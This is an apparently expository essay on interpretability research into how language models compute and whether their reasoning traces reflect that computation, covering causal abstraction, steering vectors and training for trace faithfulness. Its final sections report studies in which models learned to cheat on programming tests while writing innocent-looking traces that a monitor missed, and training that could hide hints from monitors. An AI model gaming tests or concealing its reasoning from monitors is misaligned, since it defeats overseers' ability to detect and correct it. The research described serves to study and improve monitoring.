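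Dalton next had the models write new continuations while blocked from attending to part of the text. Hiding only the statement that applied a carry did little more damage than hiding a random one, perhaps because the previous statement often gives the same carry. Hiding both statements made the final checkpoint get the relevant digit wrong significantly more often than hiding a random pair did. The first checkpoint's errors also increased, but within the margin of uncertainty, and Dalton did not establish a significant difference between the checkpoints.

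Hiding both statements also changed other digits and stopped some continuations from finishing, so not all of the damage came from losing the carry. The final checkpoint's answers still seem to depend partly on the carries it writes. The evidence for correspondence is much weaker, because no intervention reliably isolated a matching carry in the activations.

### Two ways to add on a clock

If researchers search a network for the carry and don't find it, the network may be using another algorithm. They can sometimes identify that algorithm if the network is small enough. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Their networks used a clock with 59 positions.

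After training, most of the networks represented each number as a point on a circle. In the "clock" algorithm, which other researchers had found earlier, the network adds the two angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum, 390°, is the same angle as 30°, the position of 1. To add angles given as points, the network has to multiply their coordinates, which it can do with attention.

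The "pizza" algorithm uses the midpoint of the two points instead. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 15°, and doubling that angle gives 30° again. The midpoint of 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, lies on the opposite side of the centre, at 195°, and doubling that gives 390°, which is the same as 30°. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. The possible lines divide the circle into slices, like a pizza.

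The two algorithms give different scores to a candidate answer *c* for the sum of *a* and *b*:

*clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))*

*pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))*

Here *w* is the angle between consecutive numbers, which may be a multiple of the ordinary spacing. Both scores are usually highest for the correct answer. But the pizza score has an extra factor, the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both midpoints are at the centre, so the algorithm can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. The networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings.

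Zhong and colleagues used this difference as a test. The score of the correct answer depended strongly on the distance between the two numbers in a network with fixed attention, as the pizza algorithm requires, and much less in a standard transformer. Small changes to the two inputs also had nearly symmetric effects in the network with fixed attention, which rules out the clock algorithm's multiplication. For each circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores.

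The clock formula explained about 75% of the variation even though the network was not using it. A good fit to the outputs is therefore weak evidence that a network uses an algorithm until researchers have compared it with the fit of a rival algorithm. Zhong and colleagues also found that changing the network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it abruptly from one algorithm to the other, and that some networks ran several imperfect versions in parallel.

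*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks use the same algorithm when described at a higher level. In both, groups of neurons respond to numbers at roughly regular intervals, so each group narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates. Combining several groups leaves only one candidate. This resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a number's remainders after division by 3 and by 4 determine its remainder after division by 12. The match is approximate because 59 is prime and doesn't divide into equal intervals. Whether the two kinds of network use the same algorithm therefore depends on how detailed the description is.

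### Several algorithms in one network

The clock and pizza descriptions make different claims that researchers can test, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found incompatible descriptions of a single network that pass the same tests perfectly. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler operations. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

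The network was small enough to search exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues first looked for parts of it that could compute XOR on their own, and found 85. Each part had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logical operations. They then started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

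Larger networks had more possible explanations, and fewer than 2% of all the networks had exactly one such mapping. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. These toy networks have only four distinct inputs, so different descriptions can easily agree on all of them. A language model doing addition receives far more varied inputs. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why.

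Sutter and colleagues proved more generally that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, provided the alignment map can be as complicated as we like and some fairly mild assumptions hold. The main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input, and that every layer has activations that could produce each possible output.

The carry shows roughly why this works. Suppose a layer still contains all the information about 36 and 59. A complicated enough map could recover the digits, compute the carry, and put it in one coordinate. After we swap that coordinate, the reverse map could produce whatever activations make the network write 85. The test would succeed perfectly even if the network had never computed a carry, because the map would have computed it instead.

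Sutter and colleagues found such maps in practice. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, recording which of the two names is repeated. With a non-linear map, accuracy on the test reached 100% for language models with random weights, which can't do the task. With linear maps, accuracy came close to 100% only after the model had finished training.

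### Which maps to allow

The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps. Unlike a complicated map, a rotation can't compute a carry from raw digits, so success with a rotation is better evidence that the network computed the carry. Dalton's search used rotations, so its low scores are informative. A more flexible map might have scored 100% on the same model, but we would have learned nothing about the model from that score.

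Sutter and colleagues object that this depends on an assumption about how networks store information. If a network encodes a variable non-linearly, a rotation will miss it, but allowing every non-linear map makes the test meaningless. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. Researchers never fully settled a similar argument over probes, which can also become powerful enough to do the model's computation themselves.

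In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard defend causal abstraction and tie the choice of maps to which operations on a network should count as evidence that it implements an algorithm. They report that researchers have found non-linear representations in small networks, including some trained to repeat sequences of symbols, but they know of no example in which a pretrained large language model represents a causal variable non-linearly. This makes linear maps a reasonable starting point for language models, although the lack of examples could also be because researchers have mostly looked for linear representations.

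The experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest a partial solution, which is to report how complicated the map had to be and how well the same kind of map works on an untrained network. As their models trained, simpler maps became sufficient. If a linear map works on a trained network but fails on an untrained one, it captures structure that training produced, although other algorithms may fit equally well.

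*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) avoids choosing one explanation by proposing a way to estimate whether two networks share an interpretation without first working out what it is. Méloux and colleagues also raise the possibility that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control what the network does. By that standard, the two-path description of Haiku's addition would be good enough as long as it kept predicting the results of new swaps, even if another description predicted them equally well.

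## Inferring an algorithm from traces and activations

For most problems, unlike addition, researchers have no obvious algorithm to look for inside a model. *We Need An Algorithmic Understanding of Generative AI* (Eberle, McGee and colleagues, 2025) proposes taking candidate algorithms from computer science. Its research programme, AlgEval, starts with known algorithms for a task, then checks whether a model's attention and activations match what each one predicts.

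AlgEval treats algorithms as having a vocabulary of algorithmic primitives, which are small operations such as copying a token or finding the nearest neighbour, and a grammar, which is how they combine. Eberle and colleagues want researchers to build a shared library of primitives, simple tasks that require them, and the mechanisms that carry them out. Researchers would then study how the primitives combine, and test whether the primitives matter by disabling them.

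### Looking for search in a seven-room hotel

In their case study, Eberle and colleagues described a hotel to two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion weights. The lobby connects to rooms O and G, O connects to W and Q, and G connects to V and M. Each model had to say, yes or no, whether someone could get from the lobby to W.

Breadth-first search and depth-first search are two obvious candidates. Breadth-first search visits O and G before any of the rooms beyond them. Depth-first search follows one branch to its end, visiting O, W and Q before G. Eberle and colleagues assumed that each layer might carry out one step. At each layer they found the two rooms with the most similar activations, treated that pair as the step, and compared the sequence of pairs with every possible run of both algorithms. Even though they allowed gaps between matching steps, on average only 18% of the steps matched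 breadth-first search and 24% matched depth-first search. The activations also changed smoothly from layer to layer, with no sign of separate steps.

The attention scores showed a clearer pattern. In 14 of the smaller model's 32 layers, the last token attended significantly more to rooms on the correct path than to rooms on the wrong one, and the reverse was true in only three. Attention peaked on W around layers 13 and 14 and shifted to the correct response around layer 19. The larger model gave similar results. Eberle and colleagues conclude that the models probably direct attention gradually along the path to the goal rather than searching exhaustively.

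The low scores are good evidence against one step per layer, but weak evidence against search. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), a small transformer trained on such problems stored the set of points reachable from each point and gradually merged these sets. In the hotel, the lobby's set would first contain O and G, then gain W when merged with O's set. This is a search, but it would match neither candidate. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs a transformer with *k* layers that can look ahead 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps, which is 129 steps for ten layers. Some networks do work layer by layer, such as a six-layer model described in *Spectral Journey* (2025) that found paths in trees by repeating a mechanism at each layer. The paper's own model instead compared distances between learned representations.

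The task may not have required search. In the four prompts that Eberle and colleagues list, the goal is W, Q, V or M, and all four rooms can be reached from the lobby. A model that answered yes whenever the description mentioned the goal room would be right on all four prompts.

### Fifty groups of activations

*AlgoTrace* (Lippl, McGee and colleagues, 2026) works in the opposite direction. Its researchers, three of whom also worked on AlgEval, first look for groups in the activations, then decide what each group does. They mainly studied Microsoft's Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained further for reasoning, on four kinds of problem: AIME mathematics, finding paths through trees, the travelling-salesperson problem, and 3-SAT (deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions).

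The travelling-salesperson problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In one six-city example, City 5 is the closest to City 0, at a distance of 37. Starting from City 0, the nearest-neighbour heuristic visits City 5 first and then repeatedly moves to the closest unvisited city, which gives the route 0, 5, 4, 1, 3, 2, 0 with a length of 195. A brute-force search would compare all 60 round trips.

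Lippl and colleagues ran the models' written solutions through Phi-4 and recorded its activations at layer 17 of 40 for every token. They then sorted these activations into 50 groups using k-means clustering, a standard method that puts each activation in the group with the closest average. They did this separately for each kind of problem, usually with about ten solutions.

To label a group, they read its tokens and the words around them. One group appeared where the model picked the closest city, so they called it "nearest_neighbor". Others seemed to generate a new route, compute its length, or compare and verify routes. They also had GPT-4o label each group from 50 sample tokens, each with 15 tokens of context on either side. GPT-4o's labels were mostly similar to theirs but sometimes vaguer. For example, it described the nearest-neighbour group as "selecting best path based on edge weights",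 which would fit many other methods. Among the 46 groups it labelled in Phi-4-Reasoning's travelling-salesperson solutions, eight were linguistic patterns such as punctuation, and three groups corresponded to addition signs.

The groups capture more than individual words. In solutions by another model, Qwen3-8B, the same kinds of number fell into different groups depending on whether they were looked-up distances or running totals.

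### Fingerprints

The share of a response's tokens in each group makes up its algorithmic fingerprint. To compare responses with shares *f* and *g*, Lippl and colleagues add up a term for every group *i*:

*distance = Σ (fᵢ − gᵢ)² / (fᵢ + gᵢ)*

In an invented example with only three groups, one response spends 50% of its tokens on adding distances, 30% on proposing routes and 20% on comparing them. Another spends 50%, 10% and 40%. The distance between the two responses is 0 + 0.04/0.4 + 0.04/0.6, or about 0.17. Identical fingerprints have a distance of 0, and responses with no groups in common have a distance of 2.

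On travelling-salesperson problems, Phi-4-Reasoning's fingerprints were all similar. Phi-4's fell into two sets, one from responses that tried a brute-force search and the other from responses that guessed a route without improving it. Phi-4-Reasoning used more of its text to compare routes, check them and plan the final answer. The fingerprints thus revealed differences in strategy without anyone specifying the strategies beforehand.

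Phi-4 processed both models' text, so this comparison shows differences in what the models wrote, not in their activations. A group's share of the text also doesn't measure how much the model relies on the operation. With 13 cities, groups labelled nearest-neighbour made up a larger share of Phi-4's text than of Phi-4-Reasoning's. Yet when Lippl and colleagues examined the routes, Phi-4-Reasoning was much more likely to begin with a nearest-neighbour route, especially with more than eight cities. Phi-4 may have discussed the heuristic more and used it less, or Phi-4-Reasoning may have used it briefly at the start of a long response.

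### Injecting a primitive

To test the labels, Lippl and colleagues turned each group into a vector by averaging the output of 35 attention heads over the group's tokens. They chose heads that matter in simple exercises such as giving antonyms. They then added the vector to Phi-4's activations as a steering vector while the model worked on a travelling-salesperson problem, and measured whether the model did more of what the label predicted.

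The table shows the change from Phi-4's normal behaviour. The first column of results gives the largest effect Lippl and colleagues found across six layers and several strengths. The second gives the effect when they used the same layer and strength throughout. The third gives the effect of a substitute vector they built using only the 100 tokens that the original made most likely. For the two measures of position, a negative number means the behaviour came earlier.

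| Vector | Behaviour measured | Best setting | Fixed setting | Substitute vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Share of routes that follow the heuristic | +56.1% | +0.7% | +21.1% |
| Generate path | Number of different routes | +143.9% | +58.4% | +62.0% |
| Compute distance | Position of the first distance sum | −86.5% | −85.9% | −71.9% |
| Final answer | Position of the final answer | −81.5% | −60.5% | −16.2% |
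| Compare or verify (second group) | Verification words | +706.5% | −26.1% | +71.7% |
| Compare or verify (first group) | Comparison words | +1,103.7% | +30.5% | +2,458.5% |

At the best settings, each behaviour responded most to a vector with a relevant label, which would be unlikely if the labels were arbitrary. But picking the largest of many results exaggerates the effects. At the fixed setting, the nearest-neighbour effect almost disappeared, and verification words became less common. Lippl and colleagues say that the nearest-neighbour vector works better at earlier layers. This is plausible, but then someone has to find the right layer for each primitive.

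The substitute vectors test whether injection merely makes certain words more likely. In five cases the original vector had a larger effect, so it usually contains more than a push toward those words. For comparison words, the substitute worked more than twice as well as the original, so we don't need a hidden operation to explain that result.

The settings with the strongest effects also had side effects. Where the distance vector worked best, Phi-4 added up distances sooner but stopped producing new valid routes. It may have been adding up the routes already in its text instead, or the intervention may have disrupted its normal processing.

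### Moving and adding primitives

Lippl and colleagues next tested four vectors from a different task, solving AIME problems. The vectors were for solving equations, verification, planning the final answer and spatial reasoning. All four led Phi-4 to generate more routes and to follow the nearest-neighbour heuristic slightly more often, with reported increases in nearest-neighbour routes of between 2.8% and 6.2%. These increases were statistically significant, but the four vectors had much the same effect even though they were meant to represent different operations. They may all have pushed Phi-4 toward a more deliberate style of writing rather than transferring four separate skills.

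A simpler experiment gives better evidence of transfer. Lippl and colleagues made one vector from a task of naming the first point on a path and another from a task of naming the last. They injected each vector just after Phi-4 had written a route. The first vector made Phi-4 mention the route's first city more often but not its last, and the second did the reverse.

They also tested whether adding vectors combines operations. One task was to name the last point on a path, and another was to pick the point with the higher reward. In the combined task, the model had to say which of two paths ended at the point with the higher reward. Llama-3-8B could do this only when given examples, but injecting the sum of the two tasks' vectors brought its performance without examples close to that level. This worked in only some of the other models, so adding vectors isn't a general way to build procedures.

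### What an injection can establish

The labels come from the trace, so the method partly assumes what it is meant to find out. Activations encode much of what a model writes, whether or not the model uses that information. The nearest-neighbour group could therefore appear even if Phi-4 had already chosen the whole route and was describing a heuristic it hadn't used.

Injecting a vector provides useful evidence because it changes what the model does. An increase in the share of nearest-neighbour routes is harder to explain by word choice than an increase in verification words, since the model has to put the cities in the right order. But a vector can trigger an operation without being part of how the model normally performs it. Asking Phi-4 in the prompt to use the nearest-neighbour heuristic would presumably also produce more of these routes, even though the request doesn't carry out the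 heuristic.

A more direct test would change a quantity that the operation uses. If the encoded distance from City 0 to City 5 went from 37 to 57, City 4 would become the closest, at 42, and a network applying the heuristic at that step should choose it. Causal abstraction requires this kind of swap, though even success would not rule out other explanations. AlgoTrace therefore supports the claim that directions in Phi-4's activations can cause recognisable steps in its text, but gives much less support to the claim that those steps correspond to the computation behind the answer.

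### The missing rule for what comes next

Even if every label is right, a list of primitives isn't an algorithm, because it doesn't specify which operation comes next or when to stop. A model might propose a route, compute its length, compare it with the shortest so far and repeat. It might stop after ten attempts, or only when no swap of two cities makes the route shorter. Both procedures use the same primitives and could have nearly identical fingerprints, but they can give different answers.

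Lippl and colleagues did measure order to some extent, by calculating how often each group follows each other group. They found that most transitions occurred within larger blocks, such as generating routes or computing distances. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) goes further using only the text. It used language models to divide traces into nine kinds of step, including planning, checking and backtracking, and tracked sequences of up to 15 steps. These statistics describe typical orders but don't provide the rule an algorithm needs to determine the next step from the current state. Adding vectors doesn't provide that rule either, because the sum doesn't depend on their order.

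A researcher can instead start with a complete procedure, as AlgEval recommends. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, used a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and the player tries buttons for several rounds before naming the biased one. Bayes' rule determines how to update after each round:

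*new probability of a button ∝ old probability × probability of the observed colour if that button is biased*

Each button starts with a probability of 25%. If button A shows red, its probability becomes 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.5), or 37.5%. Guiomar and colleagues added parameters for departures from this ideal, such as forgetting early evidence, and fitted them to the choices of people and models. The fitted model predicts a hidden quantity at every round, and the activations of the smaller gpt-oss model tracked these predictions. This hypothesis includes the update rule that a list of primitives lacks. The activations provide only correlational evidence for it, and a different procedure might predict similar quantities.

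In November 2026, Dalton knew of no work that had established that a reasoning model used a conventional algorithm, meaning one that ordinary software could run.

### New operations or better timing

If traces consist of recurring operations, reasoning training might create those operations or teach a model when to use ones it already has. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by trying to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. They used nine pairs of base and reasoning models, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Four of the reasoning models had learned by reinforcement learning alone, four by imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and one by both methods.

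For each reasoning model, they sorted its sentences into 5 to 15 categories according to their activations, then trained a steering vector for each category in the base model. The two models then ran side by side. The base model wrote the text, and whenever the two disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations selected a category and the software added the matching vector to the base model. The measure of success was

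*gap recovered = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning model's accuracy − base accuracy)*

On school mathematics problems, the largest model trained only by reinforcement learning scored 97.2%, its base model 69.5% and the hybrid 95.5%, so the hybrid recovered about 94% of the gap. Across three sets of mathematics problems, hybrids recovered an average of about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning, with steering applied to only about 5% to 12% of tokens. For models trained by imitation, the average was 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use operations it already has, while imitation also teaches it new ones.

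The choice of operation mattered. In two of the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap, while choosing categories at random recovered only 20% to 28%, and random vectors made the base model worse. Still, the hybrid relies heavily on the reasoning model. The method uses the reasoning model to find every place where the base model is about to differ from it, and trains the vectors on the reasoning model's next tokens. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figure for imitation could also mean that the method failed to find suitable vectors.

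Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, got a similar result without categories or vectors. On 120 AIME problems, reinforcement learning raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Replacing the base model's token with the trained model's wherever their first choices differed, at about 4% of positions, raised the base model's accuracy to 18.4%. Making the base model begin with "Alright" alone recovered 35% of the gain. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing the first two tokens can bring a base model close to its trained counterpart, but in Zhang's experiment fixing a second token brought no further gain. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit of the later replacements. If training teaches timing, the timing depends on the problem in a way that no simple rule has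 yet captured.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model solved only after training. When sampled repeatedly, the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. This suggests that the base model already had the ability to solve them, though the problems were fairly easy and some correct answers may have been lucky.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found a case where training did more. They trained a small transformer to solve puzzles by shortening strings of letters with fixed rules. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a", so "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". Some puzzles were too long to solve one rule at a time within the model's 256-token limit. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of the 32 test puzzles in 1,024 attempts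 each. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such puzzles within 16 attempts, because it had learned valid shortcuts such as turning "bae" directly into "a".

If each written step counts as an operation, a shortcut like this is a new operation, even though it consists entirely of rules the model already knew. Venhoff and colleagues used much broader categories, such as verifying a result, so a model could learn many new shortcuts without needing a new category. Their 76% figure is therefore compatible with reinforcement learning creating new operations that are too fine-grained for their method to detect.

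## Checking the text against the internals, and training them to agree

Checking one claim in a trace can be much quicker than working out a network's whole algorithm. If a model writes that it added two numbers, a researcher only needs to know whether the network used those numbers. Interpretability tools can provide an account of that step that doesn't come from the text. Researchers can then score traces by how well they match this account, and developers can reward a model when its traces match.

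### Two labels for every response

Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) scored three models this way in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*. The models had 8 to 9 billion weights and all wrote short traces. For each task, the team chose one strategy and gave every response two yes-or-no labels, one from the activations and one from the text.

| Task | Internal label is "yes" if | Text label is "yes" if |
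|---|---|---|
| Two-step factual questions | A probe finds the linking entity | The trace names the linking entity |
| Questions with a misleading hint | A probe indicates that the hint influenced the answer | A judge model finds signs that the model noticed the hint |
| Two-digit multiplication | A probe indicates that the model is adding the partial products it wrote | The written sum is correct for those partial products |

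In the question "Who is the mother of the spouse of Hailey Bieber?", the linking entity is Justin Bieber. For 39 × 44, a model doing long multiplication writes the partial products 156 and 1,560 and adds them to get 1,716. To train the multiplication probe, Hong and colleagues changed one partial product by up to 9 and let the model continue. If 156 becomes 160 and the model writes 1,720, it is using the written number. If it still writes 1,716, it probably recalled the answer.

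The score is based on F1, a standard measure of agreement:

*F1 for "yes" = 2 × both yes / (2 × both yes + disagreements)*

The score for "no" is calculated the same way, and the final score is the average of the two. For Qwen3-8B on multiplication, both labels were "yes" for 58.4% of responses and "no" for 10.2%, and they differed for the rest. That gives 0.79 for "yes" and 0.39 for "no", so the final score is 0.59.

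Scores ranged from 0.448 to 0.759, and accurate models did not always score well. Gemma 2 answered the most two-step questions correctly but had the lowest score on them.

The multiplication score partly measures correctness. In 26.2% of Llama 3.1's responses, the probe indicated that the model was adding its partial products, but the written sum was wrong. The score counts these responses as unfaithful, although they may accurately record a mistake.

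### Reading a trace layer by layer

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, look at activations across the whole trace instead of checking one step. Their readout is the Jacobian lens. Applying a network's output layer directly to an earlier layer assumes that the two layers encode information in the same way. The Jacobian lens first estimates how a small change at the earlier layer would affect the last one, both at the same token and at later ones. It averages this effect over many ordinary passages of text, which gives a matrix *J* for each layer:

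*token probabilities = output layer (J × activations)*

The result is a ranking of the words that the activations push the model toward writing.

Wang and colleagues took pairs of traces for the same question, one labelled faithful and one unfaithful, and divided each trace into five parts. For each layer and part, they found the words that best matched the difference between the faithful and unfaithful activations. These "anchor" words included "context", "evidence" and "check". A simple classifier then used three features of a new trace: where the anchors were strong, which ones were strong, and whether their strength kept changing in the same direction from one layer or part to the next.

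On five sets of traces, the classifier's balanced accuracy averaged about 0.75 with activations from a Qwen model and 0.74 with activations from a Llama model, where guessing would score 0.5. The best competing methods averaged 0.66 and 0.64. Small judge models that read only the text averaged about 0.54.

These results are weaker evidence about correspondence than they appear. Other models wrote most of the traces, and Wang and colleagues got the activations by running the finished text through Qwen or Llama. The classifier therefore mostly measures how one network processes another network's text. In the largest set, every answer followed a misleading hint, and a trace counted as faithful if it admitted relying on the hint. A capable reader could often judge that from the text alone, so the small judges are a weak baseline. The method also only detects unfaithful traces and doesn't train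 a model to improve any of the three properties.

### Rewarding a match

Hong and colleagues did train models to make the two labels match. The models wrote 16 responses to each training prompt. In rejection sampling, the researchers kept the responses whose labels matched, right or wrong, and fine-tuned the model on them. They also tried direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning, both with the same reward:

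*reward = task accuracy + 1 if the labels match*

The best method for each model and task raised the score by an average of 25.5%. Accuracy on the two-step and hint questions never fell by more than 1.5 percentage points, and accuracy on multiplication always rose.

Training changed how the models multiplied, making their answers depend more on the partial products they wrote. Hong and colleagues took responses whose labels had moved toward a match and replaced the partial products with wrong values. This changed the output 29% of the time before training and 72% afterwards. Choosing those responses exaggerates the effect, but the whole test set showed a smaller change in the same direction. The greater dependence on the written numbers also improved correspondence for that step.

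On the other two tasks, the same kind of test gave similar results before and after training, so training had mostly changed what the models wrote. In the hint task, the main change was that Qwen3 stopped mentioning hints that had not influenced its answer. This raises the score but does little for disclosure, because a trace doesn't need to mention such hints. It might also hide useful information from a monitor, such as a hint that the model considered and rejected.

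### Training a separate explanation

Claude 3.5 Haiku probably learned its explanation about carrying the 1 from human text. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead trained models on explanations that came from experiments. They kept the original model fixed and trained a copy to answer questions about what a direction in the original's activations represents, how patching an activation would change the original's output, and how removing a hint would change its answer.

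After training, Qwen3-8B predicted the effect of removing a hint exactly right 83.4% of the time, up from 8.9%. A Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen reached 58.1%. For activation patching, Qwen3-8B improved from 5.0% to 64.0%, and the Llama model reached 54.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that a model has some privileged access to its own internals, although similar models could also explain one another well. On one task, two close relatives of the original model explained it about as well as its own copy did.

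This training could improve disclosure, because someone could ask the trained copy whether a hint mattered. But the copy's explanation is separate from the trace, and the original model doesn't change, so its traces disclose no more than before and their dependence and correspondence stay the same. Li and colleagues warn that people must check such explanations against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

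### Stopping once the answer is available

Reasoning models often keep writing after they could give their final answer. Parekh and Goyal (*Drop the Act*, 2026) trained models to do less of this with a method called ProFIL. They forced the model to answer after each step of a trace and labelled every step after the first correct answer as "theater". They then trained a probe to recognise these steps and froze it.

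During reinforcement learning, a frozen copy of the original model processes each new trace, and the probe scores the copy's activations. If the average score is too high, the response gets no reward, even if its answer is right. Parekh and Goyal report that theater fell by between 11% and 100% across four sets of tasks, but some of these figures are based on very few cases.

| Task | Theater with ordinary training | Theater with ProFIL |
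|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.6% | 0% |
| Programming | 26.7% | 7.6% |
| Tool use | 52.7% | 46.8% |
| General knowledge | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The 100% reduction in school mathematics was a drop from three traces in 500 to none. Only the programming result is clearly larger than chance would produce. On the programming problems, final accuracy fell from 21.4% to 18.3%, a difference of four problems out of 131, although peak accuracy during training was higher with ProFIL.

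The method may improve dependence on average, because it removes text written after the answer is available. It doesn't make the answer depend more on the remaining steps, and it doesn't target disclosure or correspondence. Parekh and Goyal acknowledge that their labels can't show whether the visible steps caused the answer. The labels also count any check after the first correct answer as theater, even though a model solving a new problem has no correct answer to compare its own with.

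### Rewarding informative traces

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reward traces that help to predict the output. The model writes several traces and outputs for each prompt. For an output *o* and its own trace *r*, the reward is based on

*log P(o | prompt, r) − log [average of P(o | prompt, r′) over all the traces r′]*

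If an output has a probability of 80% after its own trace and averages 20% across all traces, the difference is log 4, or about 1.39. If every trace gives it 80%, the difference is zero. The average of this quantity estimates mutual information, which measures how much the trace reveals about the output beyond what the prompt does.

Anwar and colleagues tested the information reward on three tasks where a model could cheat. In one, the model saw two of the three tests for a program and could cheat by writing code that passed only those two. They also rewarded the model when a monitor reading the trace found no sign of cheating. Without the information reward, the model learned to cheat while writing innocent-looking traces. Adding the information reward stopped the cheating on the programming task and kept it from starting on a mathematics task. On the third task, turning mathematical statements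 into formal code, the model cheated less but did not stop.

The reward directly encourages dependence because it is higher when different traces lead to different outputs. It can improve disclosure of a plan to cheat, but not necessarily of a cue in the prompt. If a hint makes the model answer C whatever it writes, every trace predicts C equally well, and the reward is zero whether or not the trace mentions the hint. The reward doesn't compare the text with any activations, so it doesn't directly encourage correspondence.

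In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, the same researchers (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) later made the reward a separate stage of training. They focused on the least informative traces and penalised the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace, to discourage it from giving its words new private meanings. They started with a model that had learned to hide its cheating on programming tasks. The training reduced its cheating rate from 86.3% to 26.6%, and a monitor detected 37.4% of the remaining cases, up from 1.4% before. Rewarding longer traces instead gave a detection rate of only 3.9% at about the same length, so extra length doesn't explain the result.

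| Training | Disclosure | Dependence | Correspondence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, hints | Mostly fewer mentions of hints that had no effect | Little change | Better match with a probe |
| Hong and colleagues, multiplication | Not tested | Improved | Improved for one step |
| Li and colleagues | Improved only in a separate explanation | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Parekh and Goyal | Not targeted | Less text after the answer is available | Not targeted |
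| Anwar and colleagues | May improve for cheating | Directly encouraged | Not targeted |

### When the reference is wrong

Interpretability tools give uncertain readings of a network, and several incompatible explanations can pass the same tests. Hong and colleagues' probes were right 83% to 91% of the time on new data, so even a perfectly faithful model might not get a perfect score.

The two-step questions show a more serious problem. In 32% to 54% of responses, depending on the model, the trace named a linking entity that the probe did not find. Hong and colleagues infer that the models had reached the answer by a shortcut. But the network must have encoded the name somewhere to write it, and the probe read only one middle layer at two positions. The probe's failure to find the name is therefore weak evidence that the models answered without using it, though they may still have done so.

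Hong and colleagues tested whether the multiplication probe was only detecting which answers were correct. In Qwen3, it gave an average score of 0.585 to wrong answers that the model had calculated from its partial products, and 0.340 to right answers that the model had recalled. In Gemma 2 the gap was smaller, 0.595 against 0.496. The probe therefore seems to detect something about how the model reached its answer.

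Hong and colleagues also compared the original references with a second tool for each task. For multiplication, they checked whether attention focused on the partial products, and this agreed with the results of changing those numbers in only 65% to 78% of responses. Agreement on the hint task was above 92%, but the second measure there was closely related to the labels used to train the probe, so it isn't an independent check. Hong and colleagues note that better tools can replace these without changing the rest of the method, but errors in the current tools still affect the scores.

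The scores can also be misleading for reasoning models. With its long reasoning mode on, Qwen3-8B scored only 0.352 on the hint task, because its traces often discussed hints that had no influence according to the probe. But when the probe did detect an influence, the trace acknowledged the hint more than 90% of the time, which is a good result for someone interested in disclosure.

### When the score improves but the trace doesn't

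Training against any measure can teach a model to satisfy the measure without improving what the measure is meant to track. An example from Hong and colleagues shows how this could happen. Before this training, the Llama model correctly answered that preschoolers doing a forward roll tend to lose the curl. The probe indicated that a misleading hint had influenced the model, but the trace didn't mention the hint. After training, the labels matched because the model mentioned the hint, but it also followed the hint to the wrong answer.

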